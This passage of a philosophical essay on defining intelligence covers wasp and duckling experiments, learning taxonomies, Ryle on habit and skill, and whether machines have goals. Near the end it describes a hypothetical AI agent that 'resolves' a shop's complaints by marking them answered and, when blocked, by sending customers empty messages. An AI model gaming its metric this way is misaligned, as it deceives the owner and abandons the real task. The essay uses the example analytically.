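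Meanwhile, Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann had repeated the test, some of them with *Ammophila*, a related wasp that hunts caterpillars.

| Test | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times; one in another colony stopped after two or three |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | One wasp broke the routine within eight trials on each of three days |
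| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp pulled the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit in all 15 trials and 10 broke the routine |

Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. Halina's claim that wasps in the replications eventually adapted is too strong, since twelve never did. But fifteen trials may have been too few, since some of Baerends's wasps took twenty.

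It is also unclear whether the ten wasps that broke the routine had learned anything. Suppose each wasp had a 4 per cent chance of skipping the visit on every trial, regardless of earlier trials. After 15 trials, about 54 per cent (0.96¹⁵) would still be repeating the routine. Of the 22 wasps that either completed the trials or broke the routine, 12 (55 per cent) were still repeating it. The totals therefore fit occasional lapses as well as they fit learning. Lapses are a less likely explanation for the Peckhams' wasp, because at that rate a wasp would break the routine within eight trials on all three days only about one time in fifty. However, she took longer on the last day than on the first, so there is no sign that she remembered the solution.

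Repeating the visit may also be sensible. Prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards, so Brockmann thinks that repositioning it and going in again is almost certainly adaptive. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so they would have to learn a new way of turning to skip it. An extra trip also takes little time or energy, and crickets are rarely moved forty times outside experiments. If repeating the visit is sensible, the wasp may not be failing Fridland's condition that an agent drops a response when it stops being appropriate.

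Some wasps change their methods when the problem is more natural. Teschner watched one try to bring a caterpillar into a burrow on a steep slope. Six times she failed to grab it quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh she held it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, braked it with her legs as she turned, and pulled it in. An animal that is inflexible at the entrance to its burrow can also be quite flexible about stocking it. Baerends found that *Ammophila* wasps look after several nests at different stages and inspect each one to see how much food it needs. When he changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest, the wasp adjusted how many she brought, and one inspection could still affect her deliveries the next day.

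### What an animal starts with

Halina argues that animals' innate abilities often guide learning rather than simply producing fixed movements. A newly hatched chick, for instance, is drawn to face-like features and to the way living things move. These preferences have to be loose enough to cover hens that look different, but specific enough to exclude most other objects. The chick then learns what its own mother looks like and can recognise her from new angles and against new backgrounds. This learning can still go wrong, as when goslings followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz.

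Her most striking example of transfer comes from Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*. They showed newly hatched mallards a pair of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. After half an hour in the dark, each duckling had ten minutes with two moving pairs of new objects, one matching and the other not. They tested whether a duckling that had first seen two matching objects would follow the new matching pair.

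*Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (Life Lines, 2016) reports that 32 of 47 ducklings followed the expected pair in the shape experiment and 45 of 66 in the colour experiment, or 68 per cent in each. If every duckling had chosen at random, about half would have done so. Fewer than two-thirds may therefore have learned the relation. If 36 per cent had learned it and the rest chose at random, half of the remaining 64 per cent would also have followed the expected pair, making 68 per cent altogether.

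The result is disputed. Jean-Michel Hupé (2017), in a *Comment* on the paper, argued that a more robust statistical analysis cast doubt on its conclusions. He reanalysed the published data and found that chance was a much more plausible explanation than the paper had suggested. Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe also criticised the analysis. Martinho and Kacelnik, in a *Response to Comments*, maintained that their analysis was the most appropriate for the experiment.

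They disagree about how to decide which pair a duckling prefers. A duckling that followed one pair six times and the other five times might have no preference, but a count of ducklings would give it the same weight as one that followed only one pair. Halina relies on the experiment without discussing this dispute, so it is safer to treat the ducklings as a promising case of transfer than as an established one.

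Her other examples depend less on a single experiment. Alexis Breen and colleagues reviewed almost 150 years of research on nest building, which people commonly attribute to instinct alone, and concluded that birds use several kinds of learning, including learning from one another. Spiders adjust their webs based on their building experience and recent catches. Mice have a dedicated brain circuit for attacking, but whether a mouse attacks depends partly on its past fights. These findings don't show that every part of each behaviour is flexible, since a bird might learn which grass to use and still weave it in much the same way every time.

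### How much association can do

Associative learning is even less suitable as a contrast to intelligence, because the term covers so many processes. The philosopher Mike Dacey argues that "association" is often a placeholder in an explanation until researchers discover the details. Psychologists may describe an animal as linking one event with another without claiming to know how its brain forms the link. In that case, we can infer little about the animal from the simplicity of the description.

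Some forms of associative learning allow a great deal of flexibility. Zohar Bronfman, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka describe one, which they call *unlimited associative learning*. An animal that has it can learn about new combinations of sights, sounds and smells, link new sequences of its own actions with their results, and connect events separated in time. It can also build on what it has already learned. For example, if a bell has come to predict food and a light then comes to predict the bell, the animal can respond to the light as a sign of food. "Unlimited" refers to the range of possible associations and doesn't mean that the animal can learn everything. From a survey of earlier research, Ginsburg and Jablonka conclude that almost all vertebrates have this ability, as do octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and some arthropods, including honeybees and cockroaches.

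Someone could object that psychologists usually mean something simpler when they attribute behaviour to association. Halina replies that associative models already vary so much that we would need a reason to exclude this one. That is a good answer to anyone who excludes "association" in general, but researchers can still usefully exclude a particular mechanism. For example, Papineau's test with the well-fed rat could rule out a fixed link between the bell and the lever.

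Association also contributes to human intelligence. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues found that people who were better at associative learning tended to do better on a range of mental tests, even after the researchers accounted for working memory and processing speed. Another task requires a person or animal to get a reward out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Researchers often hesitate to credit animals with causal reasoning in this task because a simple rule would also work. But when psychologists gave the task to human adults, the adults' performance also fitted a simple rule better than causal reasoning. Adults presumably know that unsupported objects fall, but they don't seem to use that knowledge every time. If following a learned rule could not be intelligent, these adults would not have been acting intelligently either.

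### From a tower to a network

Godfrey-Smith revises Dennett's classification of creatures, which Fridland used for her levels of learning. He adds *Humean* creatures, which learn only that one event predicts another, below Skinnerian creatures, which learn from the results of their actions. The name refers to David Hume's idea that the mind comes to link things it experiences together.

If a Humean animal happens to knock a lever and food appears, it may learn to expect food the next time the lever moves, but this gives it no reason to press the lever. A Skinnerian animal presses the lever again because pressing it brought food. Using a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, Godfrey-Smith finds Humean learning across most of the animal kingdom, even in a worm with 302 nerve cells. Skinnerian learning appears in fewer groups, and apparently only in animals that also have Humean learning.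 He is cautious about this pattern, since a lack of reports may only mean that nobody has done the right experiment, and some specialists doubt that the two kinds of learning are separate.

So the lower part of Dennett's tower survives, with one more floor. Above the Skinnerian level, Godfrey-Smith replaces it with a network of abilities that animals may have in different combinations:

- *Carnapian* creatures handle abstract relations. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can choose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looks more like the object they originally chose.
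- *Pearlian* creatures use an idea of cause. An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a tree might realise that it could shake the branch itself.
- *Mimetic* creatures copy others. Tortoises and stingrays can do this, although neither has much of a social life.
- *Tolmanian* creatures build something like a map, which helps rats and bees find their way.

An animal can be good at one of these and poor at another. New Caledonian crows are famous for making and using tools, but when Alex Taylor and colleagues gave them a puzzle similar to the one with the wind and the fruit, the birds did not produce the effect for themselves, although two-year-old children did.

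Popperian creatures, which test actions in their heads, probably build on one or more of these abilities. Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett's definition of them is too broad, because it counts any animal that uses information to filter its new behaviour, and a Humean animal can do that. People meet the stricter requirement of working out what an action would lead to before performing it, but it is uncertain whether any other species does.

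This is a problem for Fridland's suggestion that anyone who finds her lower levels too generous can draw the line for intelligence higher up, because a network has no single direction that counts as up. Requiring abstraction will include bees and may exclude octopuses, while requiring causal reasoning may exclude both. Halina would go further and drop Dennett's categories, because real animals depend on many mechanisms at once. But Godfrey-Smith's categories allow for this, since a Popperian creature can also be Skinnerian, Humean and Darwinian. Halina's objection is stronger against the idea that any animal is *merely* Darwinian or Skinnerian, and therefore rigid.

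### Why more is not always better

If mechanisms cannot separate intelligent animals from the rest, one could ignore them and rank animals by how flexibly they behave. Halina objects that having more of an ability is often no advantage. A woman known as AJ could remember every day of her life for decades, and seeing a date on television set off memories she could not stop, which she described as exhausting. Forgetting can be useful because it helps people generalise and not rely too heavily on the details of past events.

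Flexibility also has drawbacks. Alison Gopnik and colleagues found that children accept unfamiliar hypotheses more readily than adults, who prefer familiar ones even when these fit the evidence less well. Suppose a child solves every problem that has an unfamiliar solution but only half of those with a familiar one, while an adult solves every problem that has a familiar solution and no others. If eight out of ten problems have familiar solutions, the adult solves eight and the child six. If only two do, the adult solves two and the child nine. Which of them is the better problem-solver therefore depends on which problems they are likely to meet.

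Halina concludes that no single scale of intelligence will do. She also rejects using humans as the standard, because people have specialised abilities and tend to overestimate how rationally they act. A human standard would also be a poor guide to octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours around 600 million years ago. She follows the psychologist Robert Sternberg in treating intelligence as an interaction between an animal and its environment. Researchers would then ask, for example, how flexible a honeybee is at a particular task in particular surroundings, and how it achieves that flexibility.

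Under the two conditions, memory counts toward intelligence only when it helps an agent achieve its goals, so AJ's memory is not a counterexample. The child and the adult aren't counterexamples either, since both can succeed flexibly, but comparing them shows how hard it is to turn the conditions into a ranking. Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty in deciding how much each environment should count.

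### Three ways to study it

Instead of a better definition, Halina offers three strategies for research, each adapted from other people's work.

Corina Logan and colleagues recommend establishing causes within a species before comparing species. Researchers have often compared brain size with supposed intelligence across many animals, but such a correlation may reflect differences in diet, habitat or the tests themselves. It would be more informative to study individual birds of one species, find out which features of their brains affect how they solve problems, and only then see whether the same connection holds in other species.

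Another strategy is to treat intelligent behaviour as having several dimensions. Tobias Starzak and Russell Gray do this for causal understanding. They ask where an animal gets its causal information, how well it combines information from different sources, and how explicit its understanding is. One species may learn about causes only from its own actions, while another also learns by watching. In Aeon's *How a periodic table of animal intelligence could help to root out human bias*, Halina suggests that researchers could eventually arrange kinds of intelligence in something like a periodic table, without ranking them from lowest to highest.

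Taylor and colleagues propose *looking for signatures as well as successes*. A signature is a characteristic pattern of errors, biases and limits. There may be only one way to solve a problem but many ways to get it wrong, so mistakes can reveal more than successes about the underlying process. With Heinrich's crossed strings, for example, a consistent mistake set Birds 5 and 30 apart from Bird 4, although all three had succeeded on a single string. Such a mistake rules out more explanations than a score would, but it doesn't identify the mechanism by itself, because different processes might lead to the same mistake.

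Halina would keep the word "intelligence" as an *umbrella term* that researchers can use to refer to a group of phenomena before they know what these have in common. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher Colin Allen. People could investigate gold as a soft, yellow metal long before they could define it precisely. Gold turned out to be a single element, but intelligence may be more like jade, a name that covers two different minerals.

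### What a defender of the two conditions can say

Fridland's conditions do not depend on the Standard View. She already counts conditioning as learning, and she accepts that an innate ability can be intelligent if experience can improve it. If digger wasps are more flexible than philosophers supposed, she needs a different example of rigidity but can keep her definition. If newly hatched ducklings can transfer a relation to new objects, more animals meet her conditions than people expected. Halina's evidence would then extend the account without refuting it.

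A moth on bark and a flatfish on sand are both camouflaged because predators find them hard to see. The moth's pattern is fixed while the flatfish can change its colours, and asking which is better camouflaged makes little sense without specifying a background. The definition of camouflage is still useful. Similarly, intelligence could consist in flexible success even if animals achieve it in many ways and nobody can rank them all.

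This reply is convincing against the claim that different mechanisms require different definitions, but it leaves open how much flexibility is enough. The same wasp may meet both conditions when she stocks her nests but not when she is at the entrance to one of them. We can say that she is intelligent in one respect and not in the other, but that is close to Halina's advice to study particular abilities. A defender of a single definition also can't leave the mechanism completely open, because Block's conversation machine would then count as intelligent. Fridland can exclude it because she requires learning, but that requirement already restricts how an agent succeeds.

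Flexible success may also not be a single ability. In Logan's studies of great-tailed grackles, birds that adapted more readily when circumstances changed were not reliably better or faster at solving problems. Studies of people and other animals have also failed to find the connection researchers expected between flexibility and the ability to hold back a learned response. The two conditions can still describe what a grackle did on one task, but they give us little reason to expect the same bird to do well on another.

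## Whether success is necessary, and why flexibility alone falls short

A grackle that adapts readily but solves no more problems than its neighbours may be less intelligent than its adaptability suggested, or intelligence may not depend on solving problems. In that case, flexibility may be sufficient by itself, and Fridland could drop her success condition. We can find out by looking for agents that meet one condition without the other.

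### Varying at random and varying in the wrong direction

The failure of random behaviour doesn't prove that intelligence requires success. For example, a hotel guest who presses lift buttons at random varies her behaviour a great deal and seldom reaches her floor. Anyone who thinks flexibility is sufficient for intelligence can reply that she isn't flexible, because her choice of button doesn't depend on where her room is.

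A beginner steering a sailing boat is a better test. Pushing a tiller to the right turns the boat to the left, but she assumes the opposite. When she sees a rock on the left, she pushes the tiller to the right to avoid it, and the boat turns towards it. When the rock is on the right, she makes the same mistake in reverse. She is like the agent in the box example that always used a method for the wrong closure. Her steering depends on the rock's position as much as an expert's does. If responding to the situation were all that intelligence required, she would be steering as intelligently as the expert.

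A defender of flexibility could object that a truly flexible sailor would see the boat turning the wrong way and reverse the tiller. But this assumes that a change is flexible only if it brings the sailor closer to her goal. That makes success part of the definition of flexibility, so the objection doesn't show that success is unnecessary.

Consistent failure can even be evidence of intelligence. A student who guesses the answers to twenty true-or-false questions has about one chance in a million of getting them all wrong, so a student who does get them all wrong probably knows the subject and wants to fail. The beginner in the boat doesn't want to hit rocks, but she too has information that she could use once somebody corrected one mistaken assumption, whereas the hotel guest would still have everything to learn.

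### When it pays to be random

Random behaviour is sometimes the best available. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins match, and her opponent wins if they differ.

Suppose the matcher shows heads 70 per cent of the time and her opponent knows this. He shows tails every time, so she loses 70 per cent of the rounds. More generally, if she shows heads with probability p, he can limit her share of wins to the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is highest when p is 1/2, so her best choice is an even mix, which wins half the rounds on average whatever he does.

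The mix also has to be unpredictable. If she alternates between heads and tails, she shows heads half the time, but her opponent will soon notice the pattern and win every round after that. The simplest solution is to toss the coin.

It isn't obvious whether a matcher who chooses heads or tails at random in matching pennies is flexible. Her choice has 1 bit of entropy per round, but it carries no information about what her opponent is about to do, and a coin-tossing machine would do equally well. On the other hand, Fridland asks for changes that contribute to the agent's goals, and switching unpredictably does contribute, because without it the matcher would lose every round to an opponent who could predict her.

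Suppose half of the matcher's opponents can predict any bias or pattern in her play, and the other half show heads 70 per cent of the time regardless of what she does. The table gives the share of rounds she can expect to win.

| How the matcher plays | Against predictors | Against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows heads | 0% | 70% | 35% |
| Always tosses the coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
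| Tosses against predictors, shows heads against the others | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The player in the last row tosses the coin because of the opponent she is facing, and stops when she has a better option. Her way of playing depends on the situation, even though no single toss does. Playing an even mix is therefore flexible only when the player chooses it for a reason. Anyone who watched her play only against predictors couldn't tell her from the coin-tossing machine.

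Her flexibility also exposes her to a trick that would not work on the machine. Once she settles on heads, an opponent who was only pretending to be careless can switch to tails and win every round until she notices.

### Luck and habit

An agent can also succeed without flexibility, most obviously by luck. *Adaptive abilities* (Mayr and Vetter, 2023) describes two lucky archers. Bela, a complete novice, tries to hit a target with no idea how to do it, and hits it by coincidence. Charlie, a professional, is fooling around with his bow and moving at random when his arrow hits the target too.

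Charlie is flexible when he shoots seriously, and on this occasion he hits the target, but his shot is no more intelligent than Bela's. Intelligence therefore requires an agent to succeed *because* it is flexible, not just to be flexible and also succeed. This is how we should understand Halina's requirement that an agent achieve its goals through some change.

Luck is unreliable, but an agent can also succeed every time without being intelligent. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gives the examples of a clock that keeps good time and a circus seal that performs its tricks flawlessly. We call the people who regulated the clock and trained the seal intelligent, but not the clock or the seal. For Ryle, to be intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". A person who applies criteria is ready to notice and correct lapses, repeat and improve on successes, and learn from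 other people's examples.

This difference may not show in a single performance. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which it follows. A boy thinking about cricket may answer a multiplication problem by rote and give the same answer as a boy who has worked it out.

For Ryle, the second boy's answer is intelligent because of what he is able and ready to do, not because he thought about it silently first. Ryle accepts that people often plan before they act, but he denies that planning makes an action intelligent, since people can also plan stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent plan before it, that plan would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. A boy learning chess, for example, may at first make a legal move with his knight by accident. He knows how to play once he makes legal moves as a matter of course, avoids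 illegal ones, and protests when his opponent makes one, even if he can no longer state the rules.

Ryle also distinguishes skill from habit. Adults walk along a pavement without minding their steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in darkness and high wind tests her footing and is ready for emergencies. *Correcting Ryle's Mistake* (Huffermann, 2024) quotes Ryle as saying that each performance of a mere habit is a replica of earlier ones, whereas in intelligent practice earlier performances modify later ones.

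Huffermann objects that no action exactly repeats another. In 1930 the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein published a study of blacksmiths cutting metal with a hammer and chisel. The angles of their joints varied considerably from stroke to stroke, but the path of the hammer varied little. This suggests that when one joint moved differently, others compensated. Even a movement someone has made thousands of times can therefore involve flexible success at the level of joints and muscles.

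Ryle could answer that a habit repeats in the respects that matter to the person. A blacksmith, for example, cares about the hammer and not the angle of his elbow. But this answer is less convincing for Ryle's own example of smoking. Huffermann points out that a habitual smoker may refrain at a funeral out of respect, or smoke less with a newborn baby in the house. In both cases, the smoker adjusts his smoking to other things he cares about.

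A habit can also be flexible in one way and rigid in another. In a review that Huffermann quotes, the psychologists Wood and Rünger describe habits as insensitive to short-term changes in goals. Someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday may absent-mindedly drive to work. He stops at red lights and steers round cyclists, so his driving is flexible, but it serves a goal he doesn't have that day. Mayr and Vetter describe a similar case, a compulsive birdwatcher who is good at adapting how he looks for birds but not at deciding whether to look. He keeps searching even in a desert with no birds. So Ryle seems wrong that habits merely repeat themselves, but right that a habit can continue when there is no longer a reason for it.

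### When an intelligent agent fails

Anna, another of Mayr and Vetter's archers, is highly accomplished. She adjusts her posture, places the arrow correctly and applies the right force, but at the last moment a gust of wind blows the arrow off course. Although she misses, she has still exercised her ability, because it explains why she shot as she did. Mayr and Vetter conclude that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for exercising an ability.

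Intelligent failures are common outside archery too. A good chess player loses to a better one. A careful doctor prescribes the treatment that the symptoms call for, but the patient has a rare illness with the same symptoms. If the success condition means that every intelligent act must achieve its goal, these cases refute it. Wang avoids the problem by requiring only that an intelligent system try to adapt, but that requirement does not rule out the beginner in the boat, who is also trying to adapt.

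Mayr and Vetter suggest that the mark of an ability is *adaptivity*. An adaptive agent tracks her progress and adjusts to obstacles, new information and her own mistakes. She also adjusts to her other goals, for example by delaying one project that would ruin another. She need not correct anything on a particular occasion, as long as she is ready to do so.

On this account, an ability consists of many powers working together. Anna has the power to hit the target, to shoot in different ways and to shift her stance. She also has powers that organise these, such as monitoring her progress, restraining an impulse or stopping. The two groups must be connected, or she might notice that she was missing and be unable to correct it. She exercises her ability when she exercises enough of these powers, and "enough" has no sharp boundary. Mayr and Vetter say she exercises her ability to some extent even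 if she shoots carelessly and relies on ingrained movements.

They developed this account for abilities to perform actions and left thinking aside, though they expect it to apply there too. If we extend it to intelligence, Anna's shot can be intelligent even though it misses. But an act still has to come from powers that tend to help a person succeed. Without this requirement, the beginner in the boat would have the ability to avoid rocks, since she watches for them constantly and adjusts to every one.

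### Three repairs and what they cost

One way to repair the success condition is to treat success as an ability that an agent shows in suitable conditions. According to Mayr and Vetter's summary, the philosopher Romy Jaster holds that a person has an ability to do something if she does it in enough of the situations in which she intends to. Anna qualifies because she hits the target when the wind doesn't interfere, and the chess player because she beats most opponents.

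The drawback is that someone has to decide which conditions are suitable. If they are just those in which the agent succeeds, every agent that ever succeeds will qualify. A desert ant's homing would look faultless if we treated being moved by an experimenter as an unsuitable condition. The flexibility condition is about how agents cope with change, so leaving out the changes an agent can't handle removes the evidence that it is inflexible. In a passage that Huffermann quotes, Ryle expects a skilled marksman to hit the bull's-eye even if the wind strengthens, the range alters and the target moves. It seems fair to excuse Anna for missing because of a gust that came too late for any archer to allow for, but much less fair to excuse her for missing in a steady breeze.

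Looking only at success in other situations can also give an agent too much credit. The philosopher Adam Carter proposes, roughly, that someone exercises an ability if what she is doing would succeed in a wide enough range of similar situations. He accepts that, on this view, he exercises his ability to annoy his father when he raises an eyebrow at the television news, even if his father isn't there. Mayr and Vetter find this unconvincing, because he isn't watching his father's mood or adjusting to it. The goal has to guide the behaviour, and it isn't enough that the behaviour would have served the goal in other circumstances.

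Another repair is to judge behaviour by its *expected success*, the average result of acting that way on the information available. Suppose nine in ten patients with certain symptoms have a common illness, the tenth has a rare one, and each illness has a treatment that cures only that illness. A doctor who always treats the common illness can expect to cure 90 per cent of these patients. A colleague who always treats the rare one can expect to cure only 10 per cent, although he would cure the patients the first doctor fails to cure. This repair fits Ryle's distinction between stupidity and ignorance, since the first doctor makes a sensible decision without knowing which illness a patient has. It also gives the right result in matching pennies, where even the best player can expect to win only half the rounds against an opponent who can predict any pattern.

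The drawback of measuring expected success is that the result depends on whose information we use. If we use the agent's own beliefs, the beginner in the boat has excellent expected success, because she would miss every rock if tillers worked as she thinks. If we use the real frequencies, we have to decide what the agent could have found out. Suppose a cheap blood test would have distinguished the two illnesses. The doctor's decision was the best one given what she knew, but ordering the test would have let her cure everyone. If a measure ignored this, agents could score well by not looking for information. We also have to decide which patients to average over, since the rare illness may be much more common among people who have recently been abroad.

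The remaining repair is to measure success relative to difficulty. Chess ratings do something like this. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points below her opponent should score about 24 per cent of the available points, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If she wins three of ten games and loses the rest, she has lost the match but done better than expected.

It is hard to find a standard for a task's difficulty. If we measure difficulty by how often others succeed, the result depends on who the others are. Multiplying two four-digit numbers is hard for most people to do in their heads but easy for a pocket calculator. Like IQ, a relative score also doesn't show improvements that everyone shares. If every chess player suddenly became much better by the same amount, nobody's score would change.

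Success in suitable conditions seems the most useful of the three for defining intelligence, provided that we choose the conditions before we see where the agent fails and vary them enough that no single response works in all of them. Expected success is better for judging whether a particular decision was sensible, and success relative to difficulty is better for judging how impressive a result is.

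### Success at what?

None of the repairs deals directly with impossible tasks. Suppose someone removes two opposite corner squares from a chessboard and asks two people to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. One of them spends all afternoon rearranging dominoes. The other notices that the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since each domino covers one square of each colour, he concludes that the task is impossible and stops.

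Neither person covers the board, and neither could have, even in better conditions or with better luck. But the second person has clearly been more intelligent. He also succeeded in finding out whether anyone could cover the board, though we can count this as a success only if we describe his goal differently.

The same action can also succeed at one goal and fail at another. Mayr and Vetter give the example of a runner who finishes the first lap of a race but is too exhausted to go on. She has completed the lap in a way that defeats her purpose in running it.

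The goal is harder to identify when the agents are chimpanzees or small children. Fridland used an experiment with both to argue that children value how they do something as well as what they get from it. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes the experiment, which involved twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen three- and four-year-olds at nurseries in Scotland. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a box and pushed a tool into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier and did nothing useful. She then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children.

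The box came in two versions, opaque and clear. Only the clear one let an observer see that putting the tool into the top hole achieved nothing. Each participant tried both boxes, and half of each species began with the opaque one. The table gives the median percentage of tool insertions that went into the top hole.

| Participants | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
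| Chimpanzees that began with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see that it was useless, and largely dropped it once they could see inside the box. Those that began with the clear box mostly continued to leave the step out when the box was opaque, which looks like transfer, although there were only six of them. The children kept the step with both boxes.

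Both species generally got the reward, although three chimpanzees had trouble because they squashed the food into the bottom of its tube. Which species did better depends on whether the goal was to get the reward efficiently or to do what the demonstrator did.

The choice of goal also affects which species looks more flexible. The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box changed their behaviour when they could see inside, while the children hardly changed theirs. The demonstrator performed the useless step with both boxes, so a child who wanted to copy her had no reason to change, even though the lack of change might suggest a rigid routine.

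The children did respond to differences in what the demonstrator did. Horner and Whiten had her lift the door for half of the participants and slide it for the others. The typical child lifted the door every time if she had lifted it, and never if she had slid it. The typical chimpanzee lifted the door 96 per cent of the time if she had lifted it, but still did so 33 per cent of the time if she had slid it. The children's behaviour therefore depended more on the demonstrator than the chimpanzees' did, and less on whether they could see inside the box.

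Some evidence suggests that copying was the children's goal. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main experiment, she told children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room. They still copied the useless step, and usually put the bolt and door back before calling her. This makes it less likely that they were only trying to please someone who was watching.

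However, the children may have copied the step because they thought it might be necessary. Horner and Whiten ran control tests only on the chimpanzees to check whether they could tell useful actions from useless ones. Fridland reports that they ran these tests on the children, but for the children they relied on other researchers' findings with children of about the same age. Horner and Whiten also suggest that the children may have thought the step was deliberate, because they saw the demonstrator perform it three times before their first turn. In an earlier study by Want and Harris, three-year-olds saw a single demonstration in which the adult said "Oops" after an accidental action, and were able to leave that action out.

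We can't settle this by choosing whichever goal makes the children successful. By that method, we could also say that the beginner in the boat was trying to find rocks and succeeded. A further experiment could separate the two explanations by letting each child get the sticker once without touching the top of the box. A child who had copied the step as a precaution would then have no reason to keep doing it, but a child who wanted to do it the adult's way would.

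## Whose goals an artificial agent achieves

A child who copies a useless step has some goal, even if psychologists can't yet tell which, but it is less clear that a machine has one. A chess program's wins might be its programmers' successes, just as Block credited his conversation machine's puns to the people who wrote them. The success condition applies only to agents that have goals, so anyone who wants to apply it to machines has to explain where a machine's goals come from.

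Chess programs and language-model agents are both useful test cases. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes and photographs. To turn a model into an agent, engineers surround it with software, called a *harness*, that stores its notes, gives it instructions and lets it use tools such as a web browser.

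Suppose a shop owner gives an artificial agent written instructions to reduce the number of unanswered complaints in the shop's inbox to zero. The agent marks every complaint as answered without replying to any. When the email software blocks this, the agent sends each customer an empty message, which lowers the count just as well.

### The purpose of the designer or user

The simplest view is that a machine's goal is whatever its designer or user wants from it. We treat most tools this way. A watch that runs slow is a bad watch because people want watches to tell the time, and the watch needn't want anything. This view also makes failure easy to define. A chess program with a serious bug may lose every game, but its goal is still to win because that is what its designer wanted.

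However, designers and users may want different things. A programmer designs a chess program to win, and a father sets it to lose narrowly to his six-year-old. If it does, it has achieved the father's goal and not the programmer's. The complaints agent serves the company that trained the model, the company that built the harness, and the shop owner. Even the owner's instruction to reduce the number of unanswered complaints doesn't quite match her wishes, since sending an empty message arguably satisfies it.

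In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Tiago Rama accept that people assign goals to artefacts, but deny that this gives an artefact any purpose of its own. An assigned purpose may also explain little of what the machine does. The owner's wish for satisfied customers explains why she switched the agent on, but not why it sent them empty messages.

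### The function that training produced

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) looks to a machine's history to identify its goals. He starts from a common view in the philosophy of biology, that the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping it. Training can give machines functions in a similar way, since it preserves the settings that have the right effects and changes the others. But a heart has a function without being an agent that pursues goals, so having goals must require more than having a function.

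Butlin finds the difference by comparing two kinds of training. In *supervised learning*, a system receives an input, produces an output and then gets the correct answer. AlexNet, an influential image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories this way. Its label for one picture didn't affect which picture came next. In *reinforcement learning*, a system gets a reward instead of the correct answer, and its action affects the situation it faces next. To do well, it may have to give up a reward now to reach a better position later.

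In chess, for example, a program may have to sacrifice its queen to reach a position where it can give checkmate. One method of reinforcement learning, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each action, it calculates the error in that estimate:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

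Suppose γ is 0.9, a win brings a reward of 1, every estimate starts at 0, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it gives checkmate, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate for the mating move rises to 0.5. The next time it makes the sacrifice that leads to that position, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate for the sacrifice rises to 0.225, even though the sacrifice itself brought no reward.

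According to Butlin, a system has goals only if it acquired its behaviour through learning that is sensitive to what its outputs lead to. A program that learned chess from rewards for winning qualifies, but one whose programmers supplied all its chess knowledge does not, however far ahead it plans. A program that learned by supervised learning to copy the first program also fails to qualify, even if the two always play the same moves, because its training checked only whether each move matched, not what the move led to.

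The success condition may not require goals in Butlin's demanding sense. AlexNet can classify a panda correctly or incorrectly, and the copying program can win or lose. Butlin also generally denies goals to systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices don't change the situation they face. Yet such a system changes its behaviour through experience and earns more as a result, which looks very like learning in Fridland's sense. Having a function seems to be enough for a system's success to be judged, even if Butlin is right that agents have something more.

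A language model trained only to predict text has no goals on Butlin's account, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. But developers usually then train the model by reinforcement learning, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe as using people's ratings of its answers and sometimes grades from other AI models. This could give the model goals in Butlin's sense if the rewards depended on the outcome of a series of actions.

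The shop owner's task was not part of that training, but a general function can cover a particular case. The mechanism that changes a flatfish's colours evolved to match the fish to whatever it lies on, so on pale sand its function is to make the fish pale. Similarly, if training rewarded a model for carrying out its instructions, the model's function in the shop is to do what the owner asked.

Graders can reward only what they notice. If they looked only at the number of unanswered complaints, they would have rewarded an empty message as much as a helpful reply. If the model never sent an empty message during training, helping customers and lowering the count would always have occurred together, like whiteness and suitability in Zipoli Caiani's example of the stones. The model's history alone would not show which of the two it had learned to pursue.

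### The goal that best predicts behaviour

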